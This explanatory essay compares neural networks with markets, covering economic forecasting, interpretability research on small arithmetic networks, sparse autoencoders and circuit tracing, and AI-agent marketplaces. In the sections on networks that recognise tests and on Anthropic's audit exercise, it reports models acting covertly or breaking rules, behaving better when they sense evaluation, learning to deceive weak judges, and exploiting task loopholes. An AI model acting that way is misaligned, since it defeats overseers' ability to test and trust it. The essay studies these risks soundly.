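Jaraiz (2026), in *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, took the opposite approach and simulated only about 2,000 workers. His main input is a single table of what each industry buys from the others. Simulated firms start up when they see unmet demand and close when they run out of money, and he lets them organise themselves until the simulated economy matches the table. He then runs it for another twelve months to forecast growth. For Austria, his average error over nine years was 1.22 percentage points. In the five years he counts as free of crisis, it was 0.42, compared with 0.48 for WIFO,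 an Austrian research institute that he treats as the best professional forecaster.

The figure for all nine years is fairer, because no forecaster knows which years will be free of crisis. The same rules overestimated German growth by an average of 3.7 points a year and French growth by almost 2.8, which would make the forecasts useless there. Jaraiz argues that the accuracy of his Austrian forecasts comes from the table and not from the agents' rules, which are the same for every country. If so, the forecasts are poor evidence that the rules describe how people behave.

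The boldest claims are about crises. Hommes and Poledna (2026), in *Forecasting economic crises*, simulate the whole euro area. An earlier version, *Analyzing and forecasting economic crises with an agent-based model of the euro area*, reports better forecasts than those of DSGE models and vector autoregressions. It also reports that a severe crisis arises in the simulation around the time of the 2008 financial crisis, without any outside shock. This would be a great advance on the record at the start of this section, but Hommes and Poledna already knew when the crisis had happened and what economists thought had caused it. For example, their model includes investment that firms finance with debt, which many economists took more seriously after 2008. A better test would be to publish the model's forecasts from now on and count the false alarms as well as the recessions.

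### Coping without a forecast

Perhaps governments can manage without such forecasts. In *How to tame a complex system*, an essay on his site The Roots of Progress, Jason Crawford accepts that people can't fully predict or control complex systems, but argues that this doesn't matter. Farmers who can't control the rain can irrigate their fields. Almost all germs spread by a few routes, such as food, water and insects, and almost all die at high temperatures, so sanitation works even against germs that nobody has identified. Crawford concludes from engineering that people can control an unpredictable system if they know how much it varies. Engineers can't say when the next flood will come, but they can find out how high a once-in-a-century flood would be and build the levee higher.

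All his examples come from nature and engineering, but some economic policies work the same way. Unemployment insurance pays out when people lose their jobs, whether or not anyone predicted the recession. Economists rarely see a recession coming a year ahead, so this is a big advantage over spending that a government has to plan in advance.

Deposit insurance is an even better example. Thousands of American banks failed in the early 1930s, many of them after frightened depositors rushed to withdraw their money. In 1934 the federal government began to guarantee deposits up to a limit, and only nine insured banks failed that year. Deposit insurance can prevent a run without anyone having to forecast it, because depositors who know they will get their money back have little reason to withdraw it, whatever they think others will do. As with sanitation, people needed to understand only one simple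 feature of a complicated system.

Crawford's condition that we know how much a system varies is harder to meet in an economy because people, unlike rivers, change their behavior in response to safeguards. Insured depositors, for example, have less reason to care what their bank does with their money. In the 1980s many American savings institutions made reckless loans with insured deposits, and their collapse cost taxpayers more than $100 billion. When runs returned in 2008, some were on money market funds, which deposit insurance did not cover. Germs also adapt, as Crawford acknowledges, but bankers can study a new rule before it takes effect.

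Past records may also be a worse guide to financial crises than to floods. Before 2006, American house prices had not fallen sharply across the whole country since the Second World War. Lenders who were reassured by that record lent more freely, which pushed prices up and made the eventual fall worse. A government can set up unemployment insurance without knowing how bad the next recession will be, but it has to estimate the size of a crisis to decide how large a loss banks must be able to survive. The rule it chooses will also affect how much risk the banks take.

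## How far a neural network is like a market

Nobody can write down all the rules of a national economy, but the program that trains a small neural network can be a few hundred lines long, and the people who wrote it know what every line does. They still can't say in detail what the trained network will do or why, which has led several writers to compare networks to markets.

### How training works

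A neural network is a large calculation made of simple units called *neurons*. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results, and passes on the total, often replacing a negative total with zero. A training program sets the weights, so nobody has to choose them by hand. It starts with random weights, measures how wrong the network's answers are, and changes every weight slightly to reduce the error. It repeats the last two steps many times.

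Consider a network with two neurons in a row, each with one weight. The first multiplies the input by its weight, and the second multiplies the result by its own. Suppose we want an output of 3 when the input is 2, and the weights start at random values of 0.5 and 1. The output is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, which is too low by 2, so the squared error is 4.

If the first weight rose by 0.01, the output would rise by 0.02 and the squared error would fall by about 0.08, a rate of 8 per unit of weight. The rate for the second weight is 4. The program multiplies these rates by a small number, here 0.05, and raises the weights by 0.4 and 0.2. It then repeats the process with the new weights.

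| | First weight | Second weight | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| After one step | 0.9 | 1.2 | 2.16 |
| After two steps | 1.102 | 1.351 | 2.98 |

If the starting weights had been 1 and 0.5, the outputs would have been the same, but the final weights would have been swapped. Any two weights whose product is 1.5 give the right answer. Larger networks can differ in far more ways. Wolfram (2024), in *What’s Really Going On in Machine Learning?*, trained a network with about 100 adjustable numbers several times to reproduce one simple function, and got a different network each time.

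The first weight affects the output only through the second, so the program must use the second weight to calculate how to change the first. In a network with many layers, it starts from the error and works backwards one layer at a time, a method called *backpropagation*. A language model is trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. The error is large when the model gave a low probability to the word that came next.

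The program that trains a language model contains no rules for grammar, chess or good manners, but the model may end up handling all three. Like Hillis with his sorting programs, its developers can reproduce this behaviour but can't explain it.

### The comparison and its critics

The policy writer Dean Ball calls neural networks emergent orders, in the sense that Hayek applied to markets. People write the training program and collect the data, but nobody designs what the network does. Ball infers that laws requiring a perfect explanation of a network's behaviour will look worse with time, though he expects engineers to make networks fairly, perhaps even very, predictable. One reader objected that emergent orders adapt to new circumstances, which is true of a network during training but not obviously true afterwards. Ball replied that a trained network is a frozen emergent order. This is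 a reasonable account of why networks are hard to explain, but a frozen network is much less like a market, which never stops adjusting.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt compares neural networks to a broader class, *complex adaptive systems*, whose many parts adapt to their surroundings and to one another. Attempts to control such systems often backfire. For example, new roads built to relieve congestion may attract so many drivers that congestion gets worse. He concludes that standard engineering methods, such as dividing a machine into modules, will not be enough to make networks safe.

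Steinhardt also considers the objection that neurons, unlike drivers, are not agents. He answers that groups of neurons might come to behave like agents, and that a network and its users together form a larger system that adapts. The point about users is clearly right, since people constantly look for new ways to get a chatbot to do what they want. The point about groups of neurons was more speculative. Steinhardt himself wrote in 2023 that networks did not yet commonly have goals of their own or resist change.

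*A market is a neural network*, by the economist David Hugh-Jones, treats firms as neurons that turn raw materials into goods for consumers, and money as the counterpart of backpropagation. If people want more phones, they spend more on them, so phone makers buy more chips and chip makers buy more silicon. A silicon mine can respond to what consumers want without dealing with them, much as the first weight in the example responds to an error that reaches it through the second weight.

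Hugh-Jones admits that his sketch leaves a lot out, including whether satisfying consumers is like maximising any single, well-defined quantity. This is a serious gap. Training does have such a quantity, the measured error, and a small enough step in the direction given by backpropagation will reduce it unless the weights have reached a flat spot. In Scarf's three-consumer economy, prices could circle forever because nothing of this kind was steadily falling. Weights that follow the slope of a fixed error in tiny steps can't do that, because they would have to return to an error they had already left behind. (Real training takes larger steps and uses different examples each time, so the error fluctuates on its way down.)

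One commenter rejected the analogy because a trained network can give good answers to inputs that weren't in its training data, and he saw no evidence that a market can reach the right level of production in new conditions without feedback. Another replied that markets do adapt to new conditions, but that they are always training, while networks usually finish training before people use them.

*Learning From Learning Machines* (LaCroix and Bengio, 2020) compares learning systems with companies instead of whole markets. Both pursue a measurable goal, such as profit or low error, within limits that other people set, and both tend to end up at the edge of those limits. If repealing a law would let a company earn more, the company was probably already doing as much as that law allowed. Comparing learning systems with companies avoids the problem with Hugh-Jones's analogy, because a company can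 have a single goal even if the market around it does not.

### Whether networks have shortcuts

Wolfram believes that networks are hard to explain because training uses computationally irreducible processes. To see what training produces, he replaced the network with a grid of black and white cells. Each place in the grid follows either Rule 146 or Rule 4. Under Rule 4, a cell is black only if it was black before and both its neighbours were white. He wanted a pattern that would start from one black cell and die out after exactly 50 steps. He switched the rule at one random place at a time and kept each change unless it made the result worse.

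This worked, and different sequences of changes led to different solutions. A few were simple, but most looked as if they just happened to work. Wolfram compares machine learning to building a wall from whatever stones are lying around, where the only explanation for the wall's pattern is that those stones were available. He therefore expects no general explanation of how a trained network works, and thinks that insisting on one would make networks much less powerful.

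Wolfram's evidence doesn't establish this. A complicated picture can't prove that no shortcut exists, and he found that he could also solve the 50-step problem by hand, by putting the second rule in a single well-chosen place. The task had an understandable solution, but random changes usually missed it. He also allows that every irreducible system contains some regularities, and that large networks show some, such as the smooth curve of falling error during training, but he doubts whether they will tell us what we want to know.

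LaCroix and Bengio give a mathematical argument that no reasonably small set of rules can represent a deep network well. Many networks compute functions made of straight pieces, and each piece can be written as a simple rule, but the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers. Their conclusion holds for an exact list of the pieces, but there may be a shorter description of another kind. Suppose each layer folds a line in half, which takes only two neurons. After twenty layers the function has 2²⁰ pieces, more than a million, yet "fold it in half twenty times" describes it completely.

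The lack of a shortcut hardly matters for a single answer, because anyone with the network can run it to get that answer. It is harder to predict the network's answers to inputs that nobody has tried. Hillis could check a sorting network completely with 65,536 inputs, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten words, and a language model can accept much longer ones.

Peter Park's *The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) applied this worry to *mechanistic interpretability*, research that tries to explain a network's behaviour by the internal computations that produce it. Park argued that an advanced AI system and its surroundings would probably form an irreducible system, so the most efficient way to find out what the AI would do was to run it in exactly those surroundings. He thought simple, large-scale models could still make reliable but limited predictions.

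Several readers replied that details of a network might support large-scale predictions too. Nobody can predict the exact moves of the chess program AlphaZero without running it, but someone who understood roughly how it works could predict that it will beat a person. Another reader complained that the word "irreducible" turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. Park answered that any conclusion drawn from a network's internals is guaranteed only in the conditions where researchers have tested it. But one reader pointed out that hardly any science outside fundamental physics can offer such a guarantee.

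The readers made the stronger case, because Park's argument does not rule out the modest predictions that most interpretability researchers want. How many of those predictions researchers can make is still unknown. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) wrote that the number of successes was rising fast, but researchers in the field were used to scepticism and even dismissal.

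### When all the facts are available

Hayek's problem of dispersed knowledge almost disappears in a neural network, because the weights are all in one file. Anyone who has the file can also record every *activation*, the number that a neuron passes on, while the network runs. The table lists this and other differences.

| | National economy | Trained neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the parts follow | Economists have to guess them | Developers know them exactly |
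| State of the parts | Many people hold the facts separately | Researchers can read every weight and activation |
| Experiments | Nobody can rerun history with one change | Researchers can copy the network, alter any part and run it again |
| Objective | Nobody has set one for the whole | Training reduces a stated error |
| Change over time | People keep learning and adjusting | Weights usually stay fixed after training |

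A commenter on *The limited upside of interpretability* who had worked in neuroscience gave most of these as reasons networks should be much easier to study than brains. A neuroscientist may spend months training mice and then record from a tiny fraction of their neurons, while someone studying a network can load it, change it precisely and see the results at once.

These advantages have limits. Companies often keep the weights of their best models private, so outside researchers can't read them. Running a finished network again takes little compute, but repeating the training of a large one takes an enormous amount. We know from the stated objective what training measured, but not how the network came to do well on it.

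Even complete access to a system may not lead to understanding. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) showed this with the processor from an old Atari games console. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected, and built a simulation that gave the state of each one at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated the chip as if it were a brain, with the start-up of three games (Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall) as its behaviours, and studied it using standard methods from neuroscience.

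One method was to disable each transistor in turn and see which games would still start. Losing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and losing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Losing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others. The transistors do simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that have nothing to do with any particular game, but a careless researcher might conclude from these results that some of them are specific to Donkey Kong.

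Other methods were just as misleading. Jonas and Kording examined five transistors that switched on at a rate closely following the brightness of the last dot on the screen, but none was directly involved in setting that brightness. They also tested whether past activity in one region of the chip helped to predict later activity in another. The results correctly suggested that the registers, which hold numbers, affect the accumulator, which collects results. But in Pitfall the test did not detect the accumulator's effect on the registers.

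Finally, they summarised the activity of all the transistors with six patterns. Some matched real signals, including the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but identifying these signals does not explain how the chip runs a game.

Engineers understand this chip by describing it at several levels. Transistors form gates, which carry out simple logical operations. Gates form circuits that add numbers, which are part of a unit that does arithmetic. The chip as a whole repeatedly reads an instruction, carries it out and stores the result. The neuroscience methods did not recover this description, although it was true and all the data were available.

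Jonas and Kording suggested several reasons. Starting a game uses many parts of the chip at once, so disabling one transistor reveals little about its particular job. The result might have been more informative if the chip had done the same sum over and over. The six-pattern summary also assumed that effects add up, and it ignored the chip's levels. A researcher who already suspected that the chip contained an adding circuit could have looked for one, but the data did not suggest the idea. In the terms Scheall applied to Hayek, the researchers had solved the data problem but not the theory problem.

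The study tested particular methods, so it does not show that complete data are useless. Researchers studying a network can also choose any input, whereas Jonas and Kording couldn't play the games, because the simulation was too slow and lacked the hardware for a joystick. But the chip was easier to study in one respect, because a small team had designed it in parts that people could understand, and training does not require a network to have such parts.

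### From neurons to the network

Neural networks most resemble markets in how little we can learn about the whole from its parts. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu theorem shows that rational consumers can produce almost any pattern of excess demand. Similarly, George Cybenko proved in 1989 that a network with a single layer of suitable neurons between input and output can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as we like, if the layer has enough neurons. Knowing how a neuron works therefore tells us almost nothing about what a network will do.

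Economists get around their theorem by finding facts about real consumers, as Hildenbrand did with surveys of household spending. Network researchers already have the corresponding facts, since they can read the weights, but they still have to work out what billions of weights do together. This is easy in the two-neuron example, because only the product of the weights affects the output. "Multiply by about 1.5" describes the trained network without specifying each weight, which is a simple case of coarse-graining. For a large network, researchers don't know in advance which combinations of weights matter or how many do.

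### Networks that recognise a test

Neurons do not read forecasts, and studying a network with fixed weights does not change it. But a language model's input may reveal that the model is being tested. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given one of each, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people.

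In the same year, researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that awareness of being tested made models less likely to act covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule. A good test result may therefore overstate how well a model will behave in use.

This resembles the problem that Lucas found with economic models, but it is easier to investigate. Nobody could restore his sellers' old expectations, but researchers can put a neural network with fixed weights in the same situation a thousand times, with and without the clues that suggest a test, and look for differences in its internal activity.

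The problem is harder during training, when the weights do change in response to how people judge the network. Steinhardt warns against starting with judges who make many mistakes and improving them gradually. A network could learn to fool the weak judges and get a little better at deception each time the judges improved, as bacteria can evolve resistance to low doses of an antibiotic. He would use good judges from the start, so that deception is never rewarded. One reader objected that no human judge will be good enough once a network is much more capable than people. If so, Steinhardt's advice is sound but will eventually become impractical.

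### Markets made of AI agents

Neural networks can also take part in markets. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Bansal, Hua and colleagues, most of them researchers at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which AI agents based on language models act for customers and businesses. A customer's agent can search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive offers and pay. They ran markets with 33 customers and 99 businesses, and with 100 customers and 300 businesses, five times each. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one set and building contractors in the other.

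Each customer wants up to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. A purchase that meets every requirement is worth twice the usual price of the items, and any other purchase is worth nothing. For example, a customer who wants live music and a dish that usually sells for $11 gains $12 if her agent finds both for $10. If the restaurant has no music, she loses the $10. The market's score is the total of all the customers' gains and losses, which the researchers compared with the best possible total.

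GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to that result when agents received the three best matches for each request. All the models did worse when agents had to write their own searches and go through lists of ten businesses. The leading commercial models still did better than someone who picked the cheapest business with the right menu without asking about extras.

In the larger restaurant market, Bansal and colleagues found that customers did worse when searches returned a hundred businesses instead of three. Customers' total gains fell by 4.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 44 per cent for GPT-5 (which the researchers had set to do very little reasoning) and 65.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many were listed. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but models that contacted more businesses did not generally do better.

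The likely reason is that all the models tended to accept the first offer they received, so answering quickly helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering something better. An agent that writes to many unsuitable restaurants is more likely to get a bad offer first and accept it.

Gode and Sunder's random traders captured nearly all the possible gains without any intelligence, because a double auction puts every bid and offer in competition. In this market, offers arrive in separate conversations, so a customer gains from competition only if her agent waits and compares them. Better rules might therefore help as much as better models. For example, the market could hold back all offers for a minute and then show them together. These experiments used models from 2025, and newer ones may wait longer before choosing an offer.

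Bansal and colleagues could measure all this because they had invented the customers and knew what each one wanted. In a real market of AI agents, those facts would again be dispersed among customers and businesses, and reading an agent's weights would not reveal them. Businesses that noticed agents taking the first offer would also have good reason to spend money on answering faster instead of on better food. And if many customers used copies of the same model, the copies might make the same choice at the same time, like the people in Arthur's bar problem when they all have the same forecasting rules.

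## Explaining a trained network from its parts

Nobody can explain everything a language model does by reading its weights, but researchers have come close with much smaller networks. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example, a network trained to add *modulo* 113, which means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more. Hours on a clock add the same way with 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

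### A network that adds angles

The network's method is easier to follow modulo 7, where 5 + 4 is 9 − 7, or 2. A circle is divided into seven equal steps of about 51.4 degrees, and each number's angle is that many steps from zero. Then 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. The angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is a full turn plus 102.9 degrees, or two steps. This gives the answer, 2, without a separate check of whether the total was more than 7.

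The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which give the position of a point on the circle. Let *w* be the angle of one step. To add the angles of *a* and *b*, the network uses two formulas from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*)cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*)cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*)sin(*wb*)

For 5 and 4, the first line is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), or −0.22, which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees. The network then gives every possible answer *c* a score:

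cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*))sin(*wc*).

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score. The values of cos(*wc*) and sin(*wc*) never change, so the last layer can hold them in its weights.

But *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the answers on either side of the correct one also score well. Modulo 7, they score 0.62. Modulo 113, an answer that is off by one would score 0.998, and a tiny inaccuracy could put it first. The network avoids this by doing the same calculation on several circles at once. The table below gives the scores for 5 + 4 modulo 7. Each number is twice as many steps from zero on the second circle as on the first, and three times as many on the third.

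| Answer | First circle | Second circle | Third circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Only the right answer scores well on every circle. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five circles, with each number n placed 14n, 35n, 41n, 42n or 52n steps from zero, depending on the circle. If all five circles counted equally, an answer that was off by one would score about −2, and the right answer would score 5.

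Nobody had programmed any of this. Nanda and colleagues noticed that activity throughout the network rose and fell regularly as the inputs increased. They split these patterns into waves of different frequencies, one for each possible circle, and found that only a few frequencies mattered. A sum of five cosine terms accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. Of the 512 neurons in its main layer, 433 each mostly followed a single frequency, and replacing their activations with values from a formula did not change the network's accuracy.

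Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores made the network's error much larger, while removing all the others reduced it by 70 per cent. This is an explanation in the full sense, because someone who knows the network's method can predict what removing a part will do.

The explanation also solved a puzzle about training. The network was trained on only 30 per cent of the possible sums and soon memorised them, but it did badly on the rest until it had gone through its examples about 10,000 times. Researchers call this late improvement *grokking*. Nanda and colleagues found that the five-circle method had been developing since about the 1,400th pass, hidden by the memorised answers. *Weight decay*, a part of the training program that constantly shrinks the weights, eventually removed those answers. Without weight decay or something similar, grokking never happened. Nanda and colleagues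 could not predict when it would happen, however, and their analysis took a lot of manual work.

### Another way to add

A small change to the network can lead to a different method. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. In some of them, they held the *attention* mechanism constant, so it could no longer adjust how much each input influences the result. The method above, which they call the Clock, has to multiply cosines and sines, and attention makes this easier.

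The networks with fixed attention appeared to use a method they call the Pizza, which finds the midpoint between the two numbers' points on the circle. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the line identifies the answer. The weakness of this method is that a midpoint near the centre is close to every line. The score for answer *c* becomes

|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)).

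Both 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 equal 2 modulo 7. On the first circle, the Clock gives the right answer a score of 1 for both sums, but the Pizza gives it 0.90 for 5 + 4 and 0.22 for 6 + 3. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula for about 75 per cent. The network was right 33 per cent of the time with one circle and 91 per cent with three, because different circles fail on different pairs.

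Researchers still disagree about how different these methods are. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues downloaded two of Zhong and colleagues' trained networks, one of each kind, and found that activity in the first layer of neurons formed the same disc in both. They concluded that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm and that the Clock does not occur naturally. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also proposes a single, more abstract algorithm for both.

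Yet every network in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), trained to add modulo 31, counts as a Clock on one of Zhong and colleagues' measures. That measure uses the final scores, whereas Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concentrated on the first layer, and networks could be alike in one and differ in the other. The same paper reports that Clock-style waves account for 81 per cent of the variation even in artificial scores made with the Pizza formula, so a close fit is weaker evidence for a particular method than it seems. Removing frequencies cannot show which method a network uses either, because both methods use the same ones.

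*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows why networks with different random starting weights end up with different frequencies. Within each neuron, the frequencies compete during training, and one that starts out strong and well aligned grows fastest. The paper also shows that each neuron gives a noisy signal about the answer, and the noise cancels when the network adds the signals up.

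*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime turn the problem into addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 5 is 3⁵ and 4 is 3⁴, 5 × 4 is 3⁹. The powers repeat every six, so this equals 3³, or 6. If we arrange the numbers by their powers of 3, a multiplying network does the same thing as an adding one. Earlier researchers could read every weight, but multiplication looked much messier than addition because they analysed the weights with waves suited to addition. Jonas and Kording likewise had all the data on their games chip but lacked the idea they needed to make sense of it.

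A large network may not use the same method as a small one. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with eight billion weights, doesn't add months the way the small networks add numbers, even though it represents the months in a circle. To find the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 in ordinary base 10 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It uses the same 28 neurons for several kinds of sums. Studying the small networks still helped, because these neurons also work with waves, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10 instead of 12.

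### Why single neurons mislead

Most neurons in the adding network follow one frequency, but neurons in language models are rarely so simple. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei writes that researchers at Anthropic, the AI company he runs, found that a few neurons represented a single word or concept, while the vast majority responded to a mix of unrelated ones.

The usual explanation is *superposition*. A *feature* is a direction or pattern of activity in a network that stands for some property of the input or output. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a pattern spread over several of them. Suppose that two neurons, whose activity can be negative, have to represent three features of a text:

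| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Poetry | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Legal language | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| French poetry | 0.5 | 0.87 |

A feature's score is the sum of each neuron's activity multiplied by that feature's number for the neuron. A French text that is neither poetry nor law scores 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others. If later neurons replace negative scores with zero, they detect only French. A French poem scores 0.5 for French, 0.5 for poetry and −1 for legal language, which still identifies the right features. But a French legal poem makes both neurons zero, so the information is lost. Superposition works well only if few features are present at once, and most topics are absent from most texts.

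Neither neuron stands for any of the three features. Someone who watched only neuron 2 would see its activation rise for poetry and fall for contracts, and might conclude that it measures literary merit.

Researchers try to recover the features with a *sparse autoencoder*. This is a second, simpler network that converts the activity of the model's neurons into a much longer list of feature strengths, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the original activity from the list. Training makes the following total as small as possible:

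error in the rebuilt activity + *λ* × sum of the feature strengths.

The second term discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and researchers choose *λ* to set how strongly it does so. They then read the texts in which each feature is strongest and guess what it stands for. According to Amodei, Anthropic found over 30 million features in a model called Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for hesitating, literally or figuratively, and one for genres of music that express discontent. When researchers strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge even in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more.

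The list of features depends partly on the method. In the example, an autoencoder can describe a French poem as French and poetry, each with a strength of 1, for a total of 2. If it has room for a fourth feature, it can use one that means "French poetry", which lowers the total to 1 and so reduces the penalty. Both descriptions rebuild the activity perfectly. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that there is a single correct list to find. They note that the number of features, and how broad each one is, depend on how researchers set up the autoencoder.

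### Tracing one answer

A list of features does not show how a model gets from a question to an answer. To learn this, researchers look for *circuits*, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as features linked by weights that together perform a particular task. In March 2025, Anthropic published *Circuit Tracing*, which describes a method for finding circuits, and a study that applied the method to the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

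The method replaces the layers of neurons that are hardest to interpret with a *transcoder*, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but predicts the layers' output instead of reconstructing their input. The resulting *replacement model* is made of features and behaves roughly like the original. For a given prompt, researchers can then calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones and graph the main contributions.

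In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". This suggested that the model worked out the answer in two steps. But it might instead have memorised the link between Dallas and Austin, and the Texas features might have been a side effect.

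The researchers tested this in the original model by replacing its Texas activity with activity for California. The model then answered "Sacramento". If it had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state would have made no difference. This test is stronger than Jonas and Kording's removal of one transistor at a time, because the researchers predicted the new answer from the graph.

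The study also found more general mechanisms. Willison (2025) reports in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. But Anthropic's researchers estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples were successes. A graph describes the replacement model, which can differ from the original, so researchers have to check each explanation by intervening on the original model.

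### An argument from complexity

Two months later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) that this kind of research would probably fail. They began with other complex systems, citing weather forecasting, as Israeli and Goldenfeld had, and adding that psychologists rarely explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. Scientists in both fields study larger patterns because the behaviour comes from weak connections between a huge number of parts.

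Hendrycks and Hiscott next argued that AI models are complex systems too, and that this is no accident, because more complex models have turned out to be more powerful. They compared models with people. A driver often can't say why she chose one parking space over another, because too many small influences went into the choice. They thought a model's answers might likewise have no explanation simple enough for a person to grasp.

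They also argued that if a paragraph could explain the behaviour of an advanced model, whose weights take up terabytes, this might suggest that the large model was unnecessary because a far smaller one could do the same work. An explanation can be shorter if it leaves out unusual cases, but those are often the cases in which a model does something dangerous.

Finally, Hendrycks and Hiscott pointed to the field's record. In 2021 researchers thought they had found what one neuron in the language model BERT responded to, but the pattern vanished when they used a different collection of sentences. In 2023 a DeepMind team spent months studying how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. The parts they identified explained less when the format of the question changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott concluded that the field should get fewer resources and that researchers should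 study patterns of activity across many neurons instead.

The premise about other sciences is sound, but explanations from parts are still possible. Meteorologists explain rain by what happens inside clouds, without tracing molecules. Williams and colleagues similarly reply that mechanisms exist at many levels and that a mechanistic explanation need not start from the lowest one. The Dallas explanation is about features rather than single neurons.

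The argument about size is right about the adding network, which has more than 200,000 weights. A few lines explain what it does, and a one-line program can do the same job. The explanation is still true, but the network was much larger than its task required. A short explanation of one behaviour can also leave most of a large model unexplained. "Find the state, then its capital" leaves out the names of the fifty capitals, which the model has to store somewhere. So the argument counts against explaining a whole language model in a paragraph, but much less against explaining one kind of answer.

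The point about unusual cases is more serious, because in safety work a description that is right 99 per cent of the time may miss the behaviour that matters. But this point also applies to Hendrycks and Hiscott's alternative, since descriptions of patterns across many neurons leave out detail too.

Their most recent evidence came from Google DeepMind, whose researchers announced in March 2025 that they would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority after disappointing results. In one test, the autoencoders were worse at detecting harmful intent in users' messages than a linear probe, a simple method that learns one direction in the network's activity from labelled examples.

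This was a fair test of usefulness, and the autoencoders failed it. However, to train a linear probe, someone has to know what to look for and collect examples of it. An autoencoder might still find a feature nobody had thought of, which this test could not measure.

### Amodei's case for optimism

Amodei published his essay in April 2025, between DeepMind's announcement and Hendrycks and Hiscott's reply. He agreed that developers do not choose a network's mechanisms. In a footnote, he listed economies, snowflakes, cellular automata and human evolution as other systems that people understand in principle but not in detail. He left open the possibility that researchers could learn the details, pointing out that they could now identify millions of concepts in a network and trace its steps, which nobody could do a year earlier.

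He also described a test at Anthropic. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. The test is closer to practical use than the Dallas example, although Amodei does not say how many teams would have succeeded without the tools.

He hoped for the equivalent of a brain scan that would reveal whether a model tended to lie or seek power, and bet strongly that researchers would have one within five to ten years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He worried that this would be too late, because he expected extremely capable AI as early as 2026 or 2027.

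Hendrycks and Hiscott replied that a brain scan shows which regions are active during a task but does not trace thoughts neuron by neuron. The two sides disagree less on this point than they seem to. A scan that reliably detected lying would be valuable even if nobody could explain every step that led to the lie. The two sides disagree more about whether finding circuits will help anyone build such a scan.

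### How hard it is to find a circuit

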